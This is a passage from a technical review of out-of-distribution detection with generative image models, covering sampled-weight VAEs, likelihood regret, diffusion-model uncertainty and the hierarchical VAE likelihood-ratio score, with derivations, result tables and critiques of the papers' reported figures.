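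This formula has a Bayesian justification. If x were added to the training data, Bayes' rule would reweight each sampled model in proportion to w_m. D is the effective sample size, roughly the number of models that would still carry significant weight after the update. A familiar image adds little information, so most models would still count, while an unfamiliar one would shift the posterior strongly towards the few models that explain it. Researchers in active learning use the same idea to choose the most informative new training examples.

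The score is sensitive to very small differences. A gap of 5 nats between two models gives them shares of 0.993 and 0.007, and the log-likelihood of an image can run to thousands of nats. Even on familiar images, D is therefore much above 1 only if the models agree closely.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato sample the weights with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Like ordinary training, this method follows gradients computed on small batches of data, but it adds noise so that the weights keep moving among good solutions instead of settling on one. The researchers discard the first pass through the data as a warm-up and save the weights after each later pass. They use the ELBO in place of the exact log-likelihood when computing the gradient. Training takes little more computation than for a normal VAE, but scoring an input requires a likelihood estimate from every saved model.

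One variant samples only the decoder and trains a single encoder in the usual way. The other samples the encoder too, because a single encoder can assign high confidence to the wrong latent code for an unfamiliar image. All the methods in this table use VAEs, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | WAIC | Sampled decoders | Sampled decoders and encoders |
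|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.557 | 0.482 | 0.541 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.395 | 0.293 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight FashionMNIST classes and the other two | 0.565 | 0.482 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The last row averages results over five choices of the two held-out classes. This test is the hardest because the unfamiliar clothes look much like the familiar ones. Disagreement works clearly better than likelihood, but a threshold that catches 80% of the held-out clothes would still wrongly flag more than half of the familiar ones. Sampling the encoder helped only when the two image sets were very different.

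The SVHN result is less impressive than it looks in the table, because likelihood usually works when SVHN is the familiar set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one. The plain likelihood of another VAE scored 0.982 on the same pair, well above the 0.814 from disagreement. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato note that their VAE behaved the opposite way from the 2018 models, and they did not report a score for the harder direction, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

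The same score can also be computed for a point in latent space, by averaging D over images decoded from that point. Chemists who search a VAE's latent space for new molecules need such a check, because the search can reach points that decode into invalid structures. In a first test on FashionMNIST, the averaged score detected unfamiliar points better than either the distance from the typical shell of the prior or the density of the training images' codes. The test had no true labels, so it defined unfamiliar points as those whose decoded images a set of classifiers disagreed on most. This definition may favour a score that also measures disagreement.

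### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, need only one trained VAE. They measure how much better the model could describe an image if its encoder were adjusted to that image alone. The encoder turns an image into the mean and variance of a Gaussian over latent codes. During training, a single set of encoder weights φ* has to serve all images, so it may suit an unfamiliar image badly. Likelihood regret is the resulting shortfall:

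LR(x) = max_q ELBO(x; θ*, q) − ELBO(x; θ*, φ*)

Here θ* holds the trained decoder weights, which stay fixed, and q ranges over Gaussian distributions for the latent code. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of x with the trained encoder.
2. Take 100 gradient steps on the encoder's weights to raise the ELBO of x.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
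4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and restore the trained encoder before scoring the next image.

As an invented example, suppose refitting raises a shirt's score from −2,000 to −1,995 nats and a digit's from −1,500 to −1,460. The digit has the higher likelihood before and after refitting, but the detector flags it because its regret is 40 nats, compared with 5 for the shirt.

Refitting the encoder leaves log p(x) unchanged, so any increase in the ELBO comes from a smaller KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior p(z|x). Likelihood regret therefore measures how much worse the trained encoder approximates the posterior for x than the best Gaussian does. It gives little information about whether the decoder's density is right, and it is not a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty about the weights.

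Xiao and colleagues estimate both log-likelihoods with an importance-weighted bound, which averages over K codes drawn from the encoder. As K grows, this bound approaches log p(x) for almost any encoder, so the difference between the two estimates would shrink towards zero. The score therefore works in practice only if K is small enough that the encoder's quality still affects the estimates.

The decoder must stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues refitted it along with the encoder, the AUROC fell to 0.124 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and to 0.195 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. A VAE refitted in both parts can fit almost any single image, familiar or not. When only the encoder changes, the small latent code prevents this.

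The next table compares likelihood regret with earlier scores on the same VAEs. The complexity correction uses PNG files.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
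| CIFAR-10 and LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 and random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.524 | 0.936 | 0.924 |

Likelihood regret is the only score in the table that never fails outright, although it is rarely perfect. The ROC curves in the same paper give slightly different values for the first two pairs, 0.999 and 0.876. On CelebA and LSUN, whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10, likelihood regret performs modestly but still better than the other methods. At a threshold that detects 80% of the house numbers, it wrongly flags 18% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5% for the complexity correction.

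That correction fails on noise because a VAE's likelihoods are closer together than those of other models. The VAE needs only 1.86 more bits per dimension to encode noise than to encode CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.33 for Glow and 6.60 for PixelCNN. Noise also compresses very badly, so the subtracted file size outweighs the small difference in likelihood. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the background ratio suffers for a related reason, which is that the narrow latent code smooths out the pixel detail the ratio relies on.

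In the last row, likelihood regret does worse than the likelihood it is meant to replace. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, report that most newer methods also do worse than plain likelihood on pairs where likelihood already works. They argue that a new score should at least match likelihood on every pair.

The size of the VAE also matters somewhat. Quadrupling the number of channels in its layers lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.875 to 0.790. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which also increases the regret of held-out familiar images. Training with different weights on the KL term, from 0.1 to 10, made little difference.

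Refitting takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as estimating the likelihood. At that rate, 10,000 images could take up to 50 minutes. Most of the computation for WAIC goes into training five models, while likelihood regret requires refitting for every image it scores. Likelihood regret also can't be applied directly to a flow, which has no approximate encoder to refit, although Xiao and colleagues think the idea could extend to other models with a suitable set of adjustable parameters.

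### Uncertainty in diffusion models

Large image generators take too much compute to train five times, so researchers have recently looked for less demanding ways to vary their weights. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) apply a Laplace approximation to a trained diffusion model. This replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained values. The Gaussian is wider in directions where changing the weights has less effect on the training loss. To keep the calculation manageable, they vary only the last layer and ignore correlations between weights.

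Jazbec and colleagues draw five sets of weights, generate an image from the same random noise z with each, and pass the images through CLIP, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features. If v_j is the variance of feature j across the images, the uncertainty is the entropy of a Gaussian with those variances:

u(z) = ½ Σ_j log[2πe (v_j + σ²)]

The small constant σ² keeps the logarithm finite. The value of u is low when different sets of weights turn the same noise into images with similar features, and high when the images differ.

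Their main experiments test only whether this score finds poor images among the model's own output. They generated 12,000 images with models trained on ImageNet and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives results for one of the models, U-ViT. FID measures the difference between the features of generated and real images, so lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

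| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

BayesDiff, which Kou and colleagues published in 2024, also uses a last-layer Laplace approximation but measures uncertainty in pixels. It mostly gave high uncertainty to images with cluttered backgrounds and low uncertainty to images with clear ones. Generative uncertainty had the same bias when Jazbec and colleagues computed it on pixels instead of CLIP features. The bias toward plain backgrounds that distorts likelihood can therefore also distort estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Much of the improvement from generative uncertainty depends on CLIP, which limits the method to natural images.

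The realism score, which doesn't require a Bayesian model, measures how close a generated image is to real ones in the feature space of a pretrained network. It achieved much higher precision but somewhat less variety. On the other diffusion model that Jazbec and colleagues tested, it also had the better FID, 9.76 against 10.14.

Generating five extra images takes 250 runs of the network, on top of the 50 for the original. Generating a single extra image in 25 steps kept most of the benefit, with an FID of 10.36 on that second model, compared with 11.31 for random selection.

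These results do not show that the score can detect unfamiliar inputs. The score takes noise as its input, so a detector would first have to find the noise that corresponds to a given photograph. The model may also reproduce an unfamiliar photograph consistently under all five sets of weights. Jazbec and colleagues also describe methods with other aims. DECU (Berry and colleagues, 2024) trains an efficient ensemble to estimate a diffusion model's uncertainty about a given condition, such as a class label. Chan and colleagues (2024) estimate uncertainty in tasks such as sharpening a low-resolution image. Both methods require changing and retraining parts of the model, whereas the Laplace approximation works on an existing model.

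## How a hierarchical VAE is turned into a detector

Likelihood regret refits a VAE's encoder to every image it scores. Havtorn and colleagues instead leave the trained model unchanged and compare two descriptions of the same image. The first uses all the latent variables from the encoder, while the second keeps only the more abstract ones and has the model fill in the rest. The second description should be only slightly worse than the first for a familiar image, but much worse for an unfamiliar one. The method needs a hierarchical VAE because it has to separate the more abstract latent variables from the others.

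### The stack of latent layers

A hierarchical VAE with n latent layers generates an image from the top down. It draws z_n from a standard Gaussian, draws each lower layer from a distribution that depends on the layer above, and finally draws the image:

p(x, z) = p(x|z₁) p(z₁|z₂) ⋯ p(z_{n−1}|z_n) p(z_n)

The distribution p(z_i|z_{i+1}) is the conditional prior of layer i. It gives how likely each value of z_i is, given the layer above and without any information from the image. Each conditional prior is usually a Gaussian with independent components, but averaging over the layer above produces a much more flexible distribution, which is why stacking layers improves the fit.

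The encoder has to supply an approximate posterior for all the layers, and it can do so in either direction:

bottom-up: q(z|x) = q(z₁|x) q(z₂|z₁) ⋯ q(z_n|z_{n−1})

top-down: q(z|x) = q(z_n|x) q(z_{n−1}|z_n, x) ⋯ q(z₁|z₂, x)

The ELBO can train models with either kind of inference. With top-down inference, the encoder's distribution for a layer and the conditional prior depend on the same layer above, so the KL penalty splits into one KL divergence per layer. With bottom-up inference, only the top layer's term is a KL divergence, and the other terms are average log-ratios, which can be positive or negative.

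Havtorn and colleagues use bottom-up inference in their simpler model. They suspect that the top layers learn what an image depicts more easily when they depend on the layers below. They also claim that under top-down inference the top layer, z_n, has no covariance with the others. This does not follow from the formula, because a lower layer drawn from a distribution that depends on z_n will generally covary with it. One difference is that top-down inference usually gives z_n a single Gaussian with independent values, while bottom-up inference averages over samples of the layer below, which allows the values of z_n to be correlated. They leave open whether top-down inference makes detection harder.

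Their models also have skip connections, which link each layer to the one two steps away in both the encoder and the decoder, counting the image as layer 0. The encoder therefore computes z₂ from both the image and z₁, and the decoder produces the image from both z₁ and z₂. The formulas here omit these connections.

Skip connections help prevent posterior collapse, in which a latent layer carries no information about the input. Training can end in this state because a layer that ignores the image incurs no KL penalty. Havtorn and colleagues also give each layer "free bits", so reducing its penalty below 2 nats brings no reward. They apply this fully for the first 200 of 2,000 passes through the data and phase it out over the next 200. The protection is slight, since their model for colour images needs about 8,000 nats to encode a CIFAR-10 test image. Li, Wang and colleagues later reported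 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE* that posterior collapse seriously limits how well hierarchical VAEs detect unfamiliar inputs.

### From the ladder VAE to very deep models

Sønderby and colleagues introduced top-down inference in 2016 with the ladder VAE. It made deep stacks easier to train, but hierarchical VAEs still fitted images less well than autoregressive models and flows. Maaløe and colleagues' bidirectional-inference VAE, BIVA (2019), narrowed the gap by combining bottom-up and top-down paths in the encoder and adding skip connections to the decoder. In 2020, Vahdat and Kautz's NVAE lowered the best CIFAR-10 score among non-autoregressive models from 2.98 to 2.91 bits per dimension and also worked on 256 × 256 pixel images. Child's very deep VAE followed in 2021. In *Uncertainty and the Medical Interview* (2024),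 Havtorn reports that these models have up to 78 latent layers, and he considers it a key design choice that every layer receives information directly from the input.

The detector uses much smaller models. Havtorn and colleagues trained a simple bottom-up model, which they call HVAE, on greyscale and on colour images. They also trained a ten-layer BIVA, on colour images only. The table shows how many values each layer of the HVAE holds.

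| Layer | Greyscale model | Colour model |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 28 × 28 = 784 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 |
| z₁ | 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 | 16 × 16 × 128 = 32,768 |
| z₂ | 16 | 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 |
| z₃ | 8 | 32 |

The number of layers in the colour model is uncertain. The main text of the paper gives four, and Havtorn's thesis repeats this, but the paper's appendix and the published code both specify three. The paper also reports a bound for this model with the three lowest layers filled in. A three-layer model could compute that bound only by ignoring the image, so the four may not be a misprint. The sizes in the table come from the appendix.

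BIVA narrows less abruptly towards the top. The appendix gives two sets of sizes for BIVA's three lowest layers, but in both sets these layers hold at least 96% of the latent values. The other seven layers shrink gradually from 42 values to 30. BIVA fits CIFAR-10 better than the HVAE, at 3.46 bits per dimension compared with 3.74.

### Evidence that the lower layers are generic

The method assumes that the lower layers store edges and textures common to many image sets, and the upper layers store what the image depicts. Havtorn and colleagues support this with three observations.

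They first trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, then passed the same images through both encoders. The two models' features correlated strongly in early layers and less in later ones. A network trained on clothes therefore extracts much the same low-level features from a digit as a network trained on digits. This agrees with Schirrmeister and colleagues' earlier finding that flows trained on different image sets rank images in almost the same order. The drop in correlation is weaker evidence that the later features differ, because two independently trained networks can store the same information in different units, which would also reduce the correlation.

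The second observation is that the FashionMNIST model reconstructs handwritten digits about as well as clothes, although its training data contained no digits. *Outlier Detection with Hierarchical VAEs and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* calls it a well-known problem that VAEs sometimes reconstruct outliers even better than familiar inputs. Havtorn and colleagues replaced the encoder's values in the lowest layers with samples from the conditional prior. As they did this in more layers, the reconstructed digits looked increasingly like the training data. Reconstructed clothes also lost some detail, but they changed less. The lower layers must therefore have held the information needed to reconstruct digits accurately.

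The third observation comes from applying the same replacement to a BIVA trained on CelebA. In one face, sunglasses became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. In another, a man with long hair became a woman with long hair. In both cases the conditional prior replaced a rare feature with a more common one. These are individual examples, but they suggest a source of false alarms. Faces with sunglasses belong to the training distribution, yet they lose more in this kind of reconstruction than faces without glasses, so they may be scored as more unfamiliar.

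Training only maximises the ELBO, which does not require the model to divide the information this way. In his thesis, Havtorn points out that p(x) and the posterior p(z|x) are separate properties of a latent variable model. Two models can assign the same likelihood to every image and still store different information in their latent layers. Any division between texture and content therefore has to come from the architecture and the course of training. The narrow upper layers probably encourage it, since 32 values cannot store much pixel detail. A model with a different architecture might not show the same pattern.

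### Why the ELBO hides the top layers

If the decoder can restore an unfamiliar image accurately from z₁, the reconstruction term of the ELBO will be high for it. Only the KL penalty could then reveal that the image is unfamiliar. For a bottom-up model, writing z₀ for the image x, the ELBO is

ELBO(x) = E_q[ log p(x|z₁) + Σ_{i=1}^{n−1} log (p(z_i|z_{i+1}) / q(z_i|z_{i−1})) + log (p(z_n) / q(z_n|z_{n−1})) ]

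Each log-ratio sums contributions from all the values in its layer, so large layers tend to dominate. In the colour model, z₁ holds 88.8% of the latent values, z₂ holds 11.1% and z₃ holds less than 0.1%.

Suppose, for illustration, that every latent value contributes 0.1 nats to the penalty. The three layers, from lowest to highest, then contribute about 3,277, 410 and 3.2 nats. If an unfamiliar image doubles the top layer's contribution, the ELBO drops by only 3.2 nats. A 0.1% increase in the lowest layer's contribution would lower it by about as much, so ordinary variation in texture would hide the signal.

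The number of values in a layer is only a rough guide to its influence. The lowest layer of the colour model has over ten times as many values as the image, so many of them may contribute little. Havtorn and colleagues therefore give a more formal argument, using a simplified model whose decoder involves no randomness. They write its likelihood as a product of volume changes, one for each layer, as in a flow, and argue that the lowest layer's factor dominates because that layer has the most dimensions.

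That argument has two weaknesses. It assumes that no layer is larger than the one below it, with the image at the bottom, but z₁ is larger than the image in both the greyscale and the colour model. It also multiplies the volume changes of separate layers, which is not valid in general when the layers differ in size. For example, if a one-value layer sets the first coordinate of a two-value layer, and the next step stretches only the second coordinate by a factor of 100, a length in the one-value layer does not change, but the product formula gives a factor of 100. The claim that the ELBO hides the top layers therefore rests on the rough count of dimensions and on the experiments.

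### A bound that fills in the lower layers

Maaløe and colleagues had introduced a bound with BIVA in 2019 that takes the lower layers from the conditional prior. They had also reported early signs that it might help with detection. For a model with two latent layers, the derivation starts from the likelihood:

log p(x) = log ∫∫ p(x|z₁) p(z₁|z₂) p(z₂) dz₁ dz₂

Multiplying and dividing by q(z₂|x) turns the integral into an average, with z₂ drawn from the encoder and z₁ drawn from the conditional prior p(z₁|z₂):

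log p(x) = log E[ p(x|z₁) p(z₂) / q(z₂|x) ]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This gives the lower bound

L^{>1}(x) = E[ log p(x|z₁) + log (p(z₂) / q(z₂|x)) ]

If z₁ also comes from the encoder, the same steps give the ordinary ELBO, which has the additional term log (p(z₁|z₂) / q(z₁|x)). This term penalises the information that the encoder puts into z₁. L^{>1} avoids this penalty because z₁ comes from the conditional prior, but the decoder then has to reconstruct the image without any specific information about it in z₁.

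In a model with more layers, let z_{≤k} stand for the k lowest layers and z_{>k} for those above. The general bound is

L^{>k}(x) = E[ log p(x|z) + log (p(z_{>k}) / q(z_{>k}|x)) ]

where z_{>k} comes from q(z_{>k}|x) and z_{≤k} comes from p(z_{≤k}|z_{>k}). With k = 0 this is the ordinary ELBO. With k = n every layer comes from the prior, so the reconstruction has nothing to do with the image.

A bottom-up encoder normally computes z₂ from a sample of z₁, but L^{>1} is supposed to leave that sample out. Havtorn and colleagues therefore pass the mean of q(z₁|x) upwards instead, which makes the lower part of the encoder deterministic. The bound remains valid because its derivation works for any distribution q(z₂|x), although a poor choice makes it looser.

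The bound can be very loose. For CIFAR-10 images, the colour HVAE gives 3.74 bits per dimension under the ELBO, 17.8 under L^{>1} and 54.3 under L^{>2}. Even a uniform density would give only 8. The decoder was trained with accurate detail in z₁, so it predicts a narrow distribution for each pixel. When the detail is wrong, the actual pixel values get very low probability. L^{>k} is therefore useless as an estimate of the likelihood, but it can still help to compare images.

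### The difference between the two bounds

On its own, L^{>k} still contains the likelihood that made detection fail in 2018. Havtorn and colleagues found that its values for familiar and unfamiliar images continued to overlap at every k. Their score therefore subtracts it from the ELBO:

LLR^{>k}(x) = ELBO(x) − L^{>k}(x)

LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. A high LLR marks the image as unfamiliar, whereas in the ratio used by Ren and colleagues, a low value marks it as unfamiliar. Both terms of the LLR come from the same network.

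The ELBO falls short of log p(x) by KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), and L^{>k} has a gap of the same kind:

L^{>k}(x) = log p(x) − KL(p(z_{≤k}|z_{>k}) q(z_{>k}|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Subtracting this from the ELBO cancels log p(x) and leaves

LLR^{>k}(x) = KL(p(z_{≤k}|z_{>k}) q(z_{>k}|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The first divergence measures how far the approximate posterior is from the true one when the lower layers come from the conditional prior. The second measures how far the encoder's approximation is from the true posterior. If the upper layers predict the lower ones well, as they should for familiar images, the two divergences are similar and the score is low.

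The score still depends on the decoder's pixel predictions, although Havtorn and colleagues conclude that it measures divergence only in the latent space and no longer relies on the likelihood of the pixels. The true posterior depends on p(x|z), and computing either bound involves evaluating those predictions. In the colour HVAE, the ELBO gives 3.74 bits per dimension, only 7% of the 54.3 under L^{>2}. Subtracting it therefore removes little, and LLR^{>2} mostly reflects how badly the decoder predicts the pixels when it receives only z₃ from the encoder. The complexity of an image can still affect that error, even though log p(x) has cancelled.

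The score is normally positive because the ELBO is normally higher than L^{>k}. Havtorn and colleagues found this in every case, but they note that it need not hold in general. The score is negative whenever the encoder approximates the true posterior worse than the mixture of encoder and conditional prior does. If the encoder's divergence for an unfamiliar image is 30 nats and the mixture's is 20, the score is −10, which makes the image look very familiar.

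The same example shows how the score differs from likelihood regret. A badly fitting encoder increases the regret but lowers LLR^{>k}. The encoder is most likely to fit badly on unfamiliar images, so this error can make them harder to detect with LLR^{>k}.

Drawing more samples reduces the problem. Havtorn and colleagues replace the ELBO with the importance-weighted bound that Xiao and colleagues also used, here with S latent codes:

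L_S(x) = E[ log (1/S) Σ_s p(x, z^(s)) / q(z^(s)|x) ]

Havtorn's thesis explains that L_S never decreases as S grows. In the limit of many samples, the encoder's divergence disappears from the score, leaving

LLR_S^{>k}(x) → KL(p(z_{≤k}|z_{>k}) q(z_{>k}|x) ‖ p(z|x))

This limit cannot be negative. In the example, the score rises from −10 to 20. L^{>k} must not be treated the same way, or the score would shrink to zero, as likelihood regret does with many samples. Havtorn and colleagues expect detection to improve steadily as S increases. However, the mathematics guarantees only that the expected score rises for every image. Detection improves only if the score rises more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

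The score varies between runs because both terms depend on random samples. The two estimates share some of their randomness, so part of the variation cancels. Havtorn's thesis reports that the score's variance is larger than the ELBO's but smaller than that of L^{>k}. Using more samples reduces the score's variance.

### Worked figures for clothes and digits

The next table illustrates the score with averages for the HVAE trained on FashionMNIST. It lists both bounds negated, in bits per dimension, so LLR^{>1} is the L^{>1} value minus the ELBO value.

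| Images | ELBO | L^{>1} | LLR^{>1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST test images | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.056 |
| MNIST test images | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.284 |

These figures are much lower than the 2.958 bits per pixel of the 2018 Glow model because Havtorn and colleagues turn each pixel black or white at random, with its brightness as the probability of white. The familiar failure still occurs, since under the ELBO a digit takes 0.103 fewer bits per pixel than a piece of clothing, or about 81 fewer over the 784 pixels of an image.

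Filling in the lowest layer increases the average code length by 0.056 bits per pixel (44 bits per image) for clothes and by 0.284 bits per pixel (223 bits per image) for digits. The 16 values of z₂ and the 8 values of z₃ evidently predict the 1,568 values of z₁ much better for clothes than for digits. The average score is about five times as high for digits, so it ranks the two image sets correctly, but it does not show how much the scores of individual images overlap.

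The result also depends on how many layers the model fills in. For the colour HVAE, LLR^{>1} is lower on average for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images, and the order reverses only when the model fills in at least two layers.

The score can also miss images with familiar content but unfamiliar low-level statistics. Havtorn and colleagues expect this failure because the score is designed to detect unfamiliar high-level features. As a possible remedy, they describe, but did not test, a complementary bound that keeps the encoder's values in the lower layers and draws those in the upper layers from the prior.

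### Scoring a new image

With a trained model and a chosen k, the calculation has five steps:

1. Pass the image through the encoder, sampling every latent layer, and compute the ELBO from the decoder's output. For the importance-weighted version, repeat this S times and average the ratios before taking the logarithm.
2. Pass the image through the encoder again, using means instead of samples for the k lowest layers, and sample the layers above.
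3. Starting from layer k + 1, draw each lower layer in turn from its conditional prior. Decode the result and compute L^{>k}.
4. Subtract L^{>k} from the ELBO.
5. Compare the difference with the scores of held-out familiar images, and flag the new image if its score is unusually high.

Only the last step needs reference data, and those data are all familiar.

For a single k with one sample per bound, the method needs two forward passes through the encoder and decoder. Havtorn and colleagues say that checking all the levels of an n-layer model takes n − 1 passes. This seems to leave out the pass for the ELBO, since a three-layer model needs three passes to obtain the ELBO, L^{>1} and L^{>2}. The computation in one pass is roughly proportional to the number of input values times the number of layers. The time needed to check every level therefore grows with the square of the number of layers,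 which matters little for three layers but a lot for 78.

Likelihood regret takes 100 gradient steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass, so the single-sample version of LLR^{>k} needs far less computation. Importance sampling removes much of that advantage, because Havtorn and colleagues used 250 or 1,000 samples for it. Their method can still score many images in parallel, including mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar ones, because the network's weights stay the same for every image. Training took about two days for an HVAE and a week for BIVA, each on a single graphics card.

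## What the hierarchical score detected, and later attempts to improve it

Havtorn and colleagues first tested the score on the two pairs of image sets on which likelihood had failed in 2018. They trained an HVAE on FashionMNIST and tried to detect MNIST digits, then trained another HVAE and a BIVA on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect house numbers from SVHN. Each comparison used equal numbers of test images from the two sets. The table also lists results for the ELBO and the bounds L^{>k} alone, to check whether the subtraction is needed.

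| Model, familiar and unfamiliar images | Score | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE, FashionMNIST and MNIST | ELBO | 0.268 | 0.363 | 0.882 |
| HVAE, FashionMNIST and MNIST | L^{>1} | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.658 |
| HVAE, FashionMNIST and MNIST | L^{>2} | 0.533 or 0.712 | 0.750 | 0.548 |
| HVAE, FashionMNIST and MNIST | LLR^{>1} | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.036 |
| HVAE, FashionMNIST and MNIST | LLR^{>1}, 250 importance samples | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.030 |
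| HVAE, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | ELBO | 0.083 | 0.318 | 0.974 |
| HVAE, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | L^{>1} | 0.097 | 0.320 | 0.972 |
| HVAE, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | L^{>2} | 0.693 | 0.725 | 0.599 |
| HVAE, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | LLR^{>2} | 0.811 | 0.837 | 0.394 |
| BIVA, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | LLR^{>2} | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.172 |

At a threshold that catches 80% of the digits, the ELBO wrongly flags 88% of the clothes, while LLR^{>1} with 250 samples flags only 3%. With 1,000 samples, the AUROC rises slightly further, to 0.986. Detection of house numbers is much weaker. At the same 80% detection rate, the HVAE wrongly flags 39% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and BIVA flags 17%.

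The two AUROCs for L^{>2} on digits come from different tables in the same paper, and the tables agree on the AUPRC and FPR80. The lower AUROC, 0.533, is impossible if the AUPRC of 0.750 is correct. For a given AUPRC, the AUROC is lowest when a detector ranks a share a of the unfamiliar images above every familiar image and the rest below every familiar image. The AUROC then equals a, and with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images the AUPRC is 1 − ln(2/(1 + a)). An AUPRC of 0.750 therefore requires an AUROC of at least 0.558. The paper also describes L^{>2} as the best of the bounds on this pair, which fits 0.712 but not 0.533. With either AUROC, the bound alone performs far worse than LLR^{>1}.

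Compared with earlier methods, the results are good but less exceptional than the paper claims. Likelihood regret reached 0.988 on digits and 0.875 on house numbers, so it is about as accurate as LLR^{>2}. The complexity correction, applied to the same colour HVAE, reached 0.833 on house numbers, slightly better than the 0.811 from LLR^{>2}. Havtorn and colleagues write that their method outperforms WAIC with Glow, but their table lists 1.000 for WAIC with five Glows on house numbers. They also claim to outperform every method that uses class labels, but the table lists 0.991 on the same pair of datasets for one such method, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a classifier's features for an image lie from the average features of each class.

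### Where plain likelihood does better

Havtorn and colleagues also tested their HVAEs on other image sets. Some of these have white backgrounds, which makes them artificially easy to tell from FashionMNIST's clothes on black backgrounds, so they added versions with the brightness inverted. The table gives AUROCs with 1,000 importance samples and, in the last column, the number of layers filled in.

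| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | ELBO | LLR^{>k} | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.916 | 0.998 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 0.690 | 0.974 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | 0.898 | 1.000 | 2 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 0.261 | 0.954 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 0.982 | 0.999 | 2 |
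| FashionMNIST | SmallNORB, inverted | 0.965 | 0.941 | 2 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1 |
| MNIST | Omniglot, inverted | 0.862 | 0.944 | 1 |
| MNIST | SmallNORB, inverted | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.939 | 1 |

Inverting the brightness of Omniglot images leaves the characters the same but lowers the ELBO's AUROC from 0.898 to 0.261. The hierarchical score's AUROC drops only from 1.000 to 0.954, so the score depends much less on whether the background is black or white. Brightness still affects it somewhat, since inverting the SmallNORB photographs lowers its AUROC from 0.999 to 0.941, slightly below the ELBO's.

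The hierarchical score most clearly underperforms likelihood when the HVAE is trained on SVHN. At the threshold that catches 80% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the ELBO wrongly flags 0.4% of the house numbers and LLR^{>1} flags 5.2%. Likelihood works well in this direction, and the hierarchical score loses that signal because log p(x) cancels out. The complexity correction and likelihood regret also did worse than likelihood on this pair.

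The score's main advantage is its consistency. Across all these tests with the HVAE, its AUROC never falls below 0.811, while the ELBO's ranges from 0.083 to 1.000. An operator who does not know what the outliers will look like may accept slightly worse results on easy pairs to avoid complete failure on hard ones. The score also passed a basic check by not separating a dataset's training images from its test images.

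It is harder to tell from these tests whether the score detects unfamiliar content, as intended, because every pair of image sets differs in both content and low-level statistics. The tests therefore do not measure the failure that Havtorn and colleagues expect when only low-level statistics differ, nor do they show that the score can detect a difference in content alone. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 would have tested the latter more directly.

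### Choosing how many layers to fill in

A detector that uses LLR^{>k} can fail if k is chosen badly. The average scores below, in bits per dimension, are calculated from the average bounds that Havtorn and colleagues report for the models trained on CIFAR-10. For detection to work, SVHN must have the higher score.

| Model | k | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 1 | 14.1 | 7.6 |
| HVAE | 2 | 50.6 | 61.4 |
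| HVAE | 3 | 72.0 | 91.3 |
| BIVA | 1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| BIVA | 2 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| BIVA | 3 | 33.8 | 56.7 |

BIVA's average scores are in the wrong order at k = 1 and the right order from k = 2, as with the HVAE. The averages do not determine the best k, because they do not reflect how much the scores of individual images overlap. BIVA's averages are further apart at k = 3 than at k = 2, yet k = 2 gave the best AUROC.

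Havtorn and colleagues chose k separately for each set of outliers, reporting whichever value gave the highest AUROC. For the HVAE trained on FashionMNIST, that was k = 1 for four of the outlier sets and k = 2 for the other three. Calculating an AUROC requires knowing which images are outliers, so the published results relied on outliers even though the training and the formula do not. The paper nevertheless lists the method among those that make no assumptions about outliers.

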